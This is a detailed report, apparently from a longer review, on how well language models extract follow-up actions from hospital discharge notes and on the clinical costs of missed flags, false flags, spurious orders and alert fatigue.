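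The results in Mullenbach and colleagues' original paper confirm that BERT's 0.668 is the average over the seven action categories, including rare ones such as imaging and "other", where BERT did poorly. The score measures how well BERT assigns categories, and it appears again, correctly, in the second-stage comparison.

Both studies also report F1 for deciding simply whether a sentence is actionable. BERT scores 0.866 and GPT-5.2 scores 0.813. BERT's score is an average over at least ten training runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.007. GPT-5.2 got 638 of the 15,591 test sentences wrong, while BERT's score implies between about 420 and 550 errors, depending on its balance of precision and recall. GPT-5.2's macro F1 is 0.895, and BERT's would be about 0.92 if calculated the same way.

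On the CLIP notes, the fine-tuned BERT classifier was better than the language model at both filtering sentences and assigning categories. This removes the main reason for having a language model filter the sentences first. Part of BERT's lead may come from learning CLIP's conventions, including the labelled headings, which would not help a hospital whose notes and definition of an action are different.

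The second-stage comparison also contains a smaller error. Dalmia and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.631 for the other BERT classifier, the one with additional training on all the MIMIC-III discharge notes. That score belongs to a version that reads each sentence without its neighbours. The version they meant to compare scored 0.661.

### What counts as one correct answer

Precision and recall also depend on what the scorer counts. Suppose a note contains three follow-up actions: repeat a chest CT in three months, stop furosemide now, and recheck potassium in a week. The CT and the furosemide each appear in two sentences, and the potassium check appears in one. A system flags one CT sentence but gives the wrong date, flags both furosemide sentences, misses the potassium check and wrongly flags an old X-ray.

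| Unit scored | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Action | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Action with correct date | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Patient | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

The CLIP scores are calculated per sentence, so they don't measure whether a model got the date right. Scoring by patient gives the most favorable result, even though this patient's potassium check would be forgotten.

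Laufer and colleagues used artificial clinic notes to measure how much dates matter. In their hybrid system, a version of BERT marks the phrases that name an action or a time and links each action to its time. Fixed rules then convert the time into a number of days, so "in two weeks" becomes 14. The researchers compared this system with a prompted GPT-4o-mini and with LLaMA-3 8B, a small model they fine-tuned on the same training notes. The table shows F1 on 259 test notes.

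| System | Action only | Action and date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.992 | 0.510 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.963 | 0.528 |

They don't report precision and recall separately, but the effect on both can be worked out. When a system names the right action with the wrong date, the stricter test counts both a false flag and a miss. The number of flags and the number of real actions stay the same, and only the number of matches falls:

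strict precision = precision × share of matched actions with the right date

strict recall = recall × share of matched actions with the right date

F1 falls by the same proportion, so for GPT-4o-mini the share is about 0.528 / 0.963, or 55%. A system with 90% precision and 80% recall for actions alone would drop to about 49% precision and 44% recall if it made date errors at the same rate as GPT-4o-mini.

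Only some of these errors would matter to a patient. LLaMA-3 read "ten mos" as 182 days instead of 300, which would bring a test forward by almost four months. GPT-4o-mini turned a nine-week follow-up into 60 days instead of 63, and the evaluation counted this as equally wrong. The answer key also treats every month as 30 days, so a model that correctly counted two calendar months from 10 March would answer 10 May, 61 days later, and be marked wrong. The hybrid system's rules use the same 30-day convention, which partly explains its perfect score on dates.

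Both language models are also old and small by current standards. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a calculator would gain most of the hybrid system's advantage.

A more serious limitation is that the hybrid system recognises only 28 kinds of action. Laufer and colleagues found 48 follow-up items in 20 real transcribed notes, and only 19 of them fitted those kinds. A quarter of the 48 were medication adjustments, which the system does not extract. Its recall across all 48 items could therefore not be more than about 40%, however well it scored on the artificial notes.

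### Do the scores understate the models?

Dalmia and colleagues think many of the models' apparent errors are correct readings that conflict with CLIP's conventions. Apartsin and Aperstein provide the best evidence that this can happen on a large scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision was 27% when they scored it against labels that covered only some of the actions in each note, and 87% on 24 notes in which an annotator had labelled every action. Most of the apparent false flags in the first test were probably real actions that nobody had labelled.

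CLIP's labels are probably not nearly that incomplete, because its annotators were supposed to mark every action in the note. Apartsin and Aperstein also count far more medication sentences as actions than CLIP does. Their result shows that missing labels can make precision look very low, but it doesn't show how much they lower it on CLIP.

Agreement among models would not show that their answers are correct either. Apartsin and Aperstein's three models agreed about 90% of the time on when an action was due, but a human check found that only 45% of their answers were right. All three tended to supply a time when the note gave none.

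To check the scores, physicians would have to review the sentences again, category by category, without seeing the existing label or the model's answer. They would also need a way to record doubt. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues had clinicians check items extracted from discharge summaries and let them mark a case "ambiguous" if the text did not clearly support either answer. The clinicians separately recorded whether an item was fabricated, omitted, changed in meaning or wrong in a detail such as the dose.

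About 212 of Claude's medication flags on the test notes were counted as false. Reviewing a random sample of 100 would be enough to estimate the share that were actually correct to within about 10 percentage points. The physicians would also have to sample the roughly 15,000 sentences that had neither a label nor a flag, because reviewing only the false flags could never lower a model's scores. If 0.5% of those sentences contained an overlooked medication action, there would be about 75 more actions to find, and Claude's recall would fall from 67% to about 53%.

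## What harm follows when a follow-up action is missed?

Most missed follow-up actions don't injure anyone, but a minority lead to patients being readmitted to hospital. In the seven English practices that Klepacz and colleagues reviewed, 8 of the 50 requests left undone led to harm. Medication problems usually appear within days or weeks, and an unread culture result can lead to sepsis in less than two weeks. A forgotten scan can delay a cancer diagnosis for months, with no symptom to alert anyone. A request that the model fails to flag does less harm than one that nobody acts on, because staff may still find it themselves. But if staff stop looking, a system that finds two-thirds of medication changes could do more harm than no system.

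### Medication changes

Forster, Murff and colleagues (2003), in *The Incidence and Severity of Adverse Events Affecting Patients after Discharge*, followed 400 consecutive patients from a teaching hospital. About one in five had new or worsening symptoms caused by their care rather than their illness, according to California Healthline's *Nearly 20% of Patients Experience Adverse Events After Hospital Stay, Study Finds*.

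Later estimates for drugs alone vary widely because researchers count different things. *The complexities of communication at hospital discharge of older patients* cites a study in which 37% of older patients had a drug-related problem within eight weeks, about half of them potentially preventable. *Failure to follow medication changes made at hospital discharge* (Weir, Motulsky and colleagues, 2020) cites another in which 11% of older patients had an adverse drug event and 27% of those events were preventable, so about 3% of patients had a preventable event. In *Proportion of patients admitted to rural and remote hospitals*, 30 of 2,220 patients (1.4%) came back within 30 days for a reason that may have involved their medication.

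None of these figures isolates the harm from missed follow-up actions, because they include side effects of drugs that were prescribed and taken correctly. Even the preventable cases include prescribing mistakes that no flag would fix. The English records are more useful here because Klepacz and colleagues matched each request in the discharge summary to what the practice did about it.

| Request to the practice | Made | Left undone | Led to harm |
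| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start a new repeat drug | 266 | 24 (9%) | 4 |
| Change a dose | 42 | 2 (5%) | 0 |
| Stop a drug | 76 | 2 (3%) | 0 |
| Carry out or check a test | 58 | 10 (17%) | 3 |

The eighth harm came from a failure to review a patient's existing drugs. The 384 medication changes do not include requests of this type. The eight harms affected seven patients, five of whom were readmitted to hospital for an average of about five days.

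Most of the drugs involved were ordinary. Of the patients who didn't get a new repeat drug, two had poorly controlled pain, one had constipation and urinary retention, and one had a flare-up of chronic lung disease. Klepacz and colleagues single out missing laxatives as a cause of readmission, although clinicians usually give them low priority. A hospital that asked for high recall only on drugs considered dangerous, such as blood thinners, would have missed most of these cases.

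Requests to stop a drug seem to fail less often than requests to start one. In *Smart About Meds (SAM)*, a pilot trial whose safety results covered 49 patients, patients left 94% of their discontinued drugs unfilled but collected only 67% of their new ones. Failing to stop a drug can cause serious harm. Spencer and colleagues give the example of patients who suffered kidney injury because nobody stopped their medicines. The two failures in the English records are too few to show how often that happens.

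CLIP's notes come from patients who had been in intensive care, where staff often pause long-term drugs. *Medication-related problems in critical care survivors* describes a study in which 5.3% of patients never had their drugs for chronic conditions restarted after discharge. CLIP's medication category covers such restarts, but a system can flag one only if someone wrote it in the note.

Evidence is mixed on whether missed medication changes cause harm. Weir and colleagues compared the discharge prescriptions of 2,655 patients in Montreal with the drugs that pharmacies later dispensed. In the first 30 days, 44% of patients did not follow at least one change. Patients who followed none of their changes had a 35% higher risk of an emergency visit, readmission or death than patients who followed all of them (95% confidence interval 6% to 71%).

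That 35% depends a good deal on statistical adjustment. The raw rates, 1.41 and 1.27 events per 100 patient-days, differ by only 11%. Weir and colleagues also note that some patients may be too ill to collect their drugs, in which case the illness explains both the unfilled prescription and the return to hospital.

Their patients came from a randomised trial whose main result is less alarming. The trial tested software that compares the list of drugs a patient took before admission with the list at discharge. *Effect of an Electronic Medication Reconciliation Intervention on Adverse Drug Events* reports that the software nearly eliminated unintended differences between the two lists but had no significant effect on adverse drug events, emergency visits or readmissions within 30 days. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.5 percentage points in adverse drug events, so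 it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Most of the differences the software removed were probably harmless, at least for the first month.

The time available to correct a missed medication follow-up depends on the drug. Today's Hospitalist's *A little information can go a long way in preventing drug problems* describes a patient who went home on potassium supplements and spironolactone, which also raises potassium, with no instructions to check his blood. He was back in hospital in less than two weeks. His case also shows that medication and laboratory follow-up overlap, because the medication change caused harm when no laboratory test followed it.

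### Scans and incidental findings

Imaging follow-up fails more often than medication follow-up, although the studies measure failure differently. Much of the research concerns lung nodules, small spots that radiologists often notice on scans done for another reason. *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines for the Management and Follow-Up* (Aunger, Yip and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews in which as few as 29–39% of patients with nodules received the follow-up that guidelines recommend. In *Clinical Relevance and Follow-Up of Incidental CT Imaging Findings for COVID-19 Diagnosis*, clinicians ignored 45 of 94 incidental findings.

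The wording of a radiology report seems to affect whether patients get follow-up imaging. In *Incidental Breast Findings on Chest CT*, 18 of 34 patients had breast imaging when the report directly recommended it, but none of 20 did when the report described it as optional, or as optional if older images were available. Some of those 20 may not have needed imaging, but a system that flags only direct recommendations would flag none of them.

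Only 3–5% of nodules turn out to be lung cancer. Aunger and colleagues describe a study of 314 patients at an American medical centre in which 22% received care that did not follow the evidence-based strategy. Among those patients, 14.5% (about 10 of 69) had a delayed cancer diagnosis, compared with none of the others.

The 14.5% is too high for nodules in general, because 14.3% of the nodules in that study were malignant, compared with 3–5% of ordinary nodules. But the two numbers are so close that, if cancer was equally common in both groups, nearly every cancer in the group with substandard care was diagnosed late. The chance that a forgotten nodule scan delays a cancer diagnosis would then be roughly the chance that the nodule is cancer, or 3–5% for an ordinary nodule. A delay doesn't always change the outcome, but early lung cancer is potentially curable with surgery or radiotherapy,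 while only about 10% of British lung cancer patients survive ten years.

The same problem occurs in emergency departments, but less often. *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department* reports that 15,347 CT scans revealed 25 previously unknown cancers, 9 of which doctors failed to recognise at the first visit. The patients most likely to be lost to follow-up were new to the hospital and went home without a follow-up appointment.

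A follow-up scan is often due months after discharge, which leaves time to correct a miss, but nothing prompts anyone to do so. Unlike a patient with an untreated infection, who gets worse and seeks help, a patient with a growing nodule may feel well until the cancer has spread. *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays*, an early survey of primary care clinicians in the US Veterans Affairs system, found that almost a third had seen a patient in the previous two weeks whose treatment was significantly delayed by a missed result. Imaging was among the results most often missed, and cancer was the diagnosis most often delayed.

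Hospitals can create the missing prompt with a tracking system that lists patients who need a scan and alerts someone when it is overdue. One system that Aunger and colleagues reviewed sends letters to clinicians once a scan is more than 30 days late. Another, which uses software and three full-time staff, raised the share of patients with timely follow-up from 65% to 84%. If 3–5% of the nodules are cancer, those 19 extra patients per 100 would mean roughly one fewer delayed diagnosis for every 105 to 175 patients tracked.

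The evidence for tracking is weaker than these numbers suggest. All 31 studies in the review reported that their intervention worked, and Aunger and colleagues rated 20 of the 21 non-randomised ones at serious or critical risk of bias. In one study, 8.2% of untracked patients had cancer within two years, compared with 0.5% of tracked patients. Tracking can't stop a nodule from being malignant, so the two groups must have been very different from the start.

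### Blood tests and cultures

*Patient safety concerns arising from test results that return after hospital discharge* (Roy and colleagues, 2005) examined test results still pending when patients left two teaching hospitals. According to The Hospitalist's *Test Results and Follow-Up Studies*, 1,095 of the 2,644 patients (41%) went home with at least one result pending. Of their 2,033 pending results, 191 potentially required action.

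The hospital doctors were unaware of almost two-thirds of the actionable results that the researchers asked them about, and 12.6% of actionable results needed urgent action. For every 1,000 patients discharged, there would be about 72 actionable results, 9 of them urgent. If doctors were unaware of urgent results as often as other actionable ones, they would not know about five or six of those 9. The true number may be lower, because laboratories usually phone doctors about the most alarming results.

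Estimates of how often clinicians fail to follow up vary widely. *Critical Test Result Recall Supporting System (CTR RSS) Improves Follow-Up among Patients* quotes 20–62% for hospital inpatients and up to 75% in emergency departments. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* cites one study in which clinicians failed to deal properly with 6.8% of abnormal result alerts and another in which the figure was 62% for abnormal glucose screening tests. The studies differ in setting and in what they count as follow-up, so their average would mean little.

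These studies count neglected results rather than injuries. The English records include only four blood tests that were not done, and one of these omissions led to harm. The patient had anaemia and spent 12 days in hospital.

A missed test result can lead to serious harm within days. AHRQ PSNet's *Treatment challenges after discharge* describes a man whose urine culture came back two days after he left hospital, showing that his antibiotic, trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole, would not work against his infection. Nobody acted on the result, and nine days later his family brought him back with severe sepsis.

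*Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* opens with the case of a child who had a urine culture the night before going home. The discharging team didn't know about the test, and the child returned several days later needing intensive care. In the hospital's records, clinicians took an average of 8.4 days to mark a result as done, and the average in one department was 44 days. Some clinicians may have acted on a result long before marking it as done, but a flag left unread in the same inbox for 8.4 days would be seen too late for many infections.

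A system that reads discharge notes can help with pending results only if the note mentions them. In one Sydney hospital, tests ordered on the day of discharge made up 47% of missed results. A doctor who has already written the summary may not add the test. The system would then miss the result even with perfect recall against the text, so a hospital would do better to take pending tests directly from the laboratory's records.

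### When a missed flag becomes a missed action

A missed flag injures a patient only if nobody else acts on the request and the inaction then does harm:

harm per missed flag = chance that nobody else acts × chance of harm if nobody acts

The English records give rough values for both. Practices left 28 of the 384 medication changes undone (7.3%), and 4 of those 28 omissions led to harm (14%). Multiplying the two rates gives about 1%, or one harm for every 96 missed flags. For tests, the rates are 17% and 30%, and their product is about 5%, or one harm for every 19 missed flags.

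The difference between the categories could be due to chance, because the 95% intervals for harm overlap. They run from about 11% to 60% for an undone test and from about 6% to 32% for an undone medication change. The test figure also combines blood tests with scans and procedures. Klepacz and colleagues looked back only over the first few months, which is too short a time for most delayed cancers to appear.

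The 1% figure also depends on staff reading summaries as carefully as they did before they had the software. Suppose hospitals request 1,000 medication changes and a system finds 67% of them, Claude Sonnet 3.5's recall on the CLIP notes. Even if staff carry out every flagged change, the system misses the other 330.

| | Changes left undone | Harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No system | 73 | 10 |
| System, and staff still read every summary | 24 | 3 |
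| System, and staff find only half of what it misses | 165 | 24 |

With careful reading, the system prevents about two-thirds of the harm. If staff come to rely on it and find only half of the unflagged changes, harm more than doubles. The break-even point is simple to calculate:

highest tolerable chance that nobody catches a miss = chance without the system / (1 − recall)

For the system to be worth having on safety grounds, staff could miss at most 7.3% / 0.33, or about 22%, of the unflagged changes, so they would have to find at least 78%. At 90% recall, they would need to find only 27%. High recall therefore matters most where staff are likely to treat the list of flags as complete.

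The example overstates the software's benefit by assuming that a flag always leads to action. Of the eight harms in the English records, Klepacz and colleagues attributed four to undocumented clinical reasoning and one each to a failed attempt to contact the patient, an unclear request, multiple discharge summaries, and a scan that the hospital was supposed to book. A flag might have helped with the multiple summaries and perhaps with some of the undocumented cases, but it would have done little for a patient whom the practice had already tried and failed to reach.

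The example also assumes that the system's misses are no harder for people to spot than other requests, but some probably are. Language models often discard requests that a note only implies, as in the warfarin example, and a hurried administrator might overlook them too. If people and software tend to miss the same requests, the chance that nobody catches a miss is higher than 7.3%, even when staff read everything.

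Pharmacists and patients, as well as the reader of the summary, might notice a problem. According to Weir and colleagues, a community pharmacist in Quebec who is unsure whether a patient should continue an old drug asks the patient and may call the hospital. Patients also try to get their own results. In the Veterans Affairs survey, almost 7% of primary care visits were to help patients get the results of tests that a specialist had ordered.

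An appointment after discharge could be another opportunity to catch a missed request, but hospitals shouldn't count on it. Of the 152 English patients whose practice saw them about their hospital stay, 127 had that contact within 14 days. Yet patients who had contact with a GP were about as likely to have an undone request as those who did not (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.36 to 2.05). The interval is wide enough that appointments could still have a substantial benefit.

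Patients with dementia, who are less likely to notice a missed follow-up themselves, had 4.6 times the odds of an undone request and 5.6 times the odds of harm. All the undone requests, and therefore all the harms, followed emergency admissions. A hospital that can't check every note for missed follow-ups could start with these patients.

### Omitted care and invented care

When a language model writes text itself, it can leave out something important or include something wrong. Two studies compared the harm from these errors, and their findings seem to conflict on which is worse.

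*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 cases based on real Stanford consultations in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. The researchers changed details to protect the patients' identities. Eight language models then suggested actions for each case, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug. The suggestions included both good and bad actions, and 4,249 remained in total after the researchers merged duplicates.

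Three physicians rated each option from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more was an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less was an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians gave the option the most extreme rating. Software matched each model's written advice to the options and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.80 versus 0.78).

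The 2026 version of the study covers 20 recent language models and four medical search tools. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Nearly every model had lower recall than precision. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing and found the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher share than for any of the models.

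The 80% figure overstates how prone the models are to omitting actions. About 64% of errors made at random would be omissions, probably because the cases offer more chances to omit something vital than to recommend something dangerous. The scoring is also strict, since the software often counts an action as omitted when the model's answer implied it but did not state it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not treat as part of the question.

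An earlier version of the study, from December 2025, scored models separately on completeness, which is similar to recall, and restraint, which is similar to precision. Models that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other (r = −0.69). The safest models had intermediate restraint. Models with very high restraint left out care that patients needed, and those with very low restraint recommended care that could hurt them. These results compare different models, so they don't show what would happen if a hospital adjusted one model's threshold.

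The study also asked 101 American doctors to write plans for the same cases, with and without help from GPT-5.4. Doctors did better with the help but often left out good recommendations the model had given them, so it is optimistic to assume that staff act on every correct flag. But combining each doctor's plan with all of the model's suggestions would have done better than either the doctor or the model. The two evidently made different mistakes, which gives some support to the idea that people can catch what software misses.

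Wu and colleagues' error rates don't apply to discharge notes. Their models had to work out what care a patient needed, whereas a system that extracts follow-up actions only has to recognise a decision a doctor has already made. Their severity ratings describe what could happen if someone followed the models' advice without adding anything, so they correspond to the harm when a follow-up action isn't carried out, rather than when a system fails to flag it.

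Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, studied a task closer to extraction. GPT-4 wrote 450 clinical notes from transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations, using 18 set-ups. Doctors marked every sentence in the notes that the transcript did not support (a hallucination) and every relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out (an omission). An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

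| | Total | Major | Share that were major |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinations | 191 | 84 | 44% |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 286 | 17% |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, and a single hallucination was indeed 2.6 times as likely as an omission to be major. But there were nine times as many omissions, so omissions accounted for 286 of the 370 major errors, or 77%. Wu and colleagues found that omissions made up a similar share of severe errors. The 77% shows where most of the danger in a set of notes comes from, while the 44% of hallucinations that were major is more relevant to a doctor looking at a single one.

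Omissions are often minor because a summary is supposed to leave things out, such as a patient's remark about last year's cold. An invented sentence, however, enters the record as fact. Negations, such as a note that contradicts something the patient or doctor had said, made up 30% of the hallucinations, and Asgari and colleagues considered these the most worrying.

Rewriting one prompt reduced both types of error. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. A set-up that first broke the transcript into separate facts made both worse, with 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations. Each set-up produced only 25 notes, so small differences mean little, but changes this large suggest that a hospital should try to improve the prompt before deciding which error to tolerate.

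The plan is the part of the note that matters most for follow-up, because doctors record tests, prescriptions and appointments there. It contained about 21% of the major hallucinations and was missing information in about 10% of the major omissions, or roughly 18 invented items and 29 missing ones. Omissions therefore outnumbered hallucinations by much less in the plan than in the notes as a whole.

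## What does a false flag cost, and when does it become a spurious order?

A false flag takes a little reading time if someone checks and dismisses it. It becomes a spurious order (a test, scan or drug change the patient doesn't need) only if someone approves it or the software places orders automatically. Doctors sometimes approve wrong suggestions. In one experiment, they gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where a language model gave a wrong one. False flags can also do harm without leading to an order, because staff who see too many may stop acting on correct flags. It is less certain whether staff are reacting to low precision or just to the number of flags.

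### From highlighted text to automatic orders

A hospital can use the same flag in at least four ways.

| Design | Who can stop a false flag | What reaches the patient if nobody does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highlight the sentence in the note | The doctor reading the note | Usually nothing, because someone would still have to write an order |
| Add a task to a worklist | The person working through the list, then the clinician who orders | A phone call or appointment, and perhaps an order |
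| Prepare an order for signature | The clinician who signs | The test, scan or drug change |
| Place the order | Nobody beforehand; a pharmacist, radiology department or patient might object later | The test, scan or drug change, which no clinician has considered |

A highlight leaves the surrounding text visible, so a doctor who sees "Chest X-ray on admission showed clear lungs" highlighted can tell immediately that nothing needs doing. If a worklist task reads only "chest X-ray", the doctor can't see the mistake, so the task should quote the sentence it came from.

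A worklist also lets someone remove false flags before they reach the doctor. In *Impact of pharmacist-evaluated clinical decision support system alerts*, pharmacists reviewed software alerts about stomach-acid drugs and messaged the clinician only if they thought the prescription needed changing. Claude Sonnet 3.5's medication flags on the CLIP notes were 48% correct. If a pharmacist dismissed four-fifths of the false ones and kept all the true ones, 82% of the flags reaching the doctor would be correct, though the pharmacist would still have to read every flag.

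When an order is already prepared, the clinician's signature is the last check on it. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* tested alerts about blood thinners that contained a replacement order, which the clinician could select without leaving the alert. A clinician can select an order without placing it, and *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial*, the plan for a trial of overdose-prevention alerts, includes a separate count of naloxone orders that doctors accept from the alert but never sign.

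The choice of design can matter more than the choice of model. For every 100 real laboratory actions in the CLIP test, GPT-5.2 raised about 27 false flags and Gemini 3 Flash about 9. The table uses invented approval rates to show how many unneeded blood tests would follow.

| Design | False flags that lead to an order | Spurious orders, GPT-5.2 | Spurious orders, Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
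| Highlight | 2% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Worklist | 10% | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Prepared order | 30% | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Automatic order | 100% | 27 | 9 |

With highlighting, GPT-5.2 finds about 8 more real actions than Gemini and leads to less than one extra blood test, so Gemini's higher precision hardly matters. With automatic ordering, finding those same actions leads to about 18 or 19 extra blood tests.

Staff respond more often to more forceful alerts. According to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, one specialist hospital's prescription-review software intercepted 96.9% of problem prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 54.2% of those that triggered warnings and 1.0% of those that triggered reminders. Part of the difference is due to the types of problem, since pharmacists had downgraded some types of alert to reminders. But more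 forceful alerts will probably also make staff act on more false flags.

### How often doctors accept wrong advice

These studies don't give an approval rate for follow-up flags, but several experiments have measured how doctors respond to wrong advice on other tasks. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answers with sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer 17 times (35%).

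Physicians gave up their own correct answer much more often when they thought at least one source supported the model's wrong answer (15 of 23 cases) than when they thought none did (2 of 25). These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may also have been harder.

A follow-up flag usually comes with the sentence that triggered it. Seeing that sentence helps the reader reject the flag if it describes an old X-ray, but makes the flag more convincing if it is a real instruction that no longer applies, such as "hold apixaban before colonoscopy" after the colonoscopy has been done. False flags of the second kind are probably the most likely to become spurious orders.

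Training in AI does not prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six invented cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These physicians scored 14 percentage points lower than the others. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss averaged about 28 points per case. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

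Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

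Rating a mammogram takes more judgement than checking whether a sentence asks for a scan, so staff will probably reject false follow-up flags more often than these figures suggest. They may do worse when rushed, because the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) relied more on AI suggestions under time pressure.

Some evidence from ordinary care is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's text wholesale. But the comparison would not have detected a doctor who occasionally accepted a wrong suggestion.

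### Unneeded drugs, blood tests and scans

A spurious drug change can injure a patient directly. Someone who stops apixaban, a blood thinner, because of an outdated instruction is at higher risk of a stroke. Someone who restarts a drug that the hospital stopped because of a side effect may get that side effect again. A pharmacist or the patient might notice the error, but a prepared order looks like any other prescription once a doctor has signed it.

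There is little evidence on how often this happens. The best comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi that tested a language model with OpenAI in 2025. The model checked clinicians' decisions during the visit and raised a red alert if it found a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 20,589 visits to clinicians who had the tool. Penda's safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. However, such reports include only harm that someone noticed and reported. The tool also checked for errors in care, not for follow-up actions.

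An unneeded blood test does little harm by itself, but its result can lead to more tests. Laboratories usually define the normal range of a test so that 95% of healthy people fall inside it. A panel of 14 independent tests would therefore give at least one abnormal result in about half of healthy patients (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%). Results in a real panel are correlated, so the true share is lower. Most doctors will recognise a marginal result as harmless, but some will repeat the test to be sure.

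A cascade of care is a series of tests and treatments that begins this way. *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey* (Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 376 American internists about cascades that began with an unexpected finding unrelated to the reason for the test. Nearly all had seen one. The table shows the share of physicians who reported each consequence.

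| Consequence of a cascade | Physicians reporting it |
| --- | --- |
| New invasive test | 77% |
| Emergency department visit | 55% |
| Hospital admission | 51% |
| Psychological harm to a patient | 68% |
| Financial burden on a patient | 58% |
| Physical harm to a patient | 16% |
| Wasted time and effort for the physician | 69% |

These are shares of physicians, not of patients, so they don't give the risk from a single unneeded test. Most of the physicians (91%) had seen a cascade find something important and treatable. But 31% saw a fruitless cascade at least once a month, while 15% saw a useful one that often. A third said the test that started their most recent cascade may not have been appropriate. More than half of these recent cascades began with imaging.

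*A Just Standard* describes how researchers at UK Biobank, a large British health study, compared two ways of checking research scans from 1,000 healthy volunteers. When a radiologist reviewed every scan, 179 people had a possible problem, of whom 21 turned out to have a serious diagnosis and 158 were false positives. When radiographers, who operate the scanners, chose which scans the radiologist should check, there were only 13 false positives, but this method missed 16 of the 21 serious diagnoses. Full review therefore produced about nine extra false positives for each extra serious diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may not have been worth finding early.

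If spurious scans gave results similar to those of Biobank's volunteers, every 100 scans would lead to follow-up that found nothing serious for about 16 patients and a serious diagnosis for about 2. On the CLIP notes, MedGemma-27B raised about 50 more false imaging flags than DeepSeek-V3.2 across 100 patients. If each flag automatically became an order, those extra flags would lead to about 50 unneeded scans, and about 8 patients would need further appointments or tests before doctors could reassure them. Recent hospital patients are older and sicker than Biobank's volunteers, so their scans would probably show more incidental findings.

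### The work of checking flags

Checking flags takes time, even when staff stop every false one. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the radiologist Curtis Langlotz said that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which detections are real. *Workload and workflow implications*, a review of decision-support software in general practice, found ten articles that mentioned alert fatigue, which is when staff start to miss or ignore alerts because there are so many. None of the ten reported shorter consultations.

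Researchers seldom measure the time each alert takes. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that reported it. A rough estimate is still possible. Claude raised about two false medication flags per CLIP note. At that rate, an English practice that receives four discharge summaries a day for older patients would have to dismiss about 2,100 a year. This would take 18 hours at 30 seconds per flag, or 71 hours if someone has to open the patient's record and each flag takes two minutes. English summaries are probably shorter than the CLIP notes, so the real number of flags should be lower.

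These flags would add to the many reminders and alerts clinicians already receive. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary care clinicians at community clinics in and around New York City between 2010 and 2013. Each year, a typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders, such as those about vaccines, and about 1,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

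In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) combined studies of drug-interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%.

An override rate is a poor measure of how many useful alerts clinicians ignore. If only 20% of alerts are correct, a clinician who overrides 80% of them may be making no mistakes. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% in the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, so hospitals with the same override rate can differ widely in how many useful alerts their clinicians ignore.

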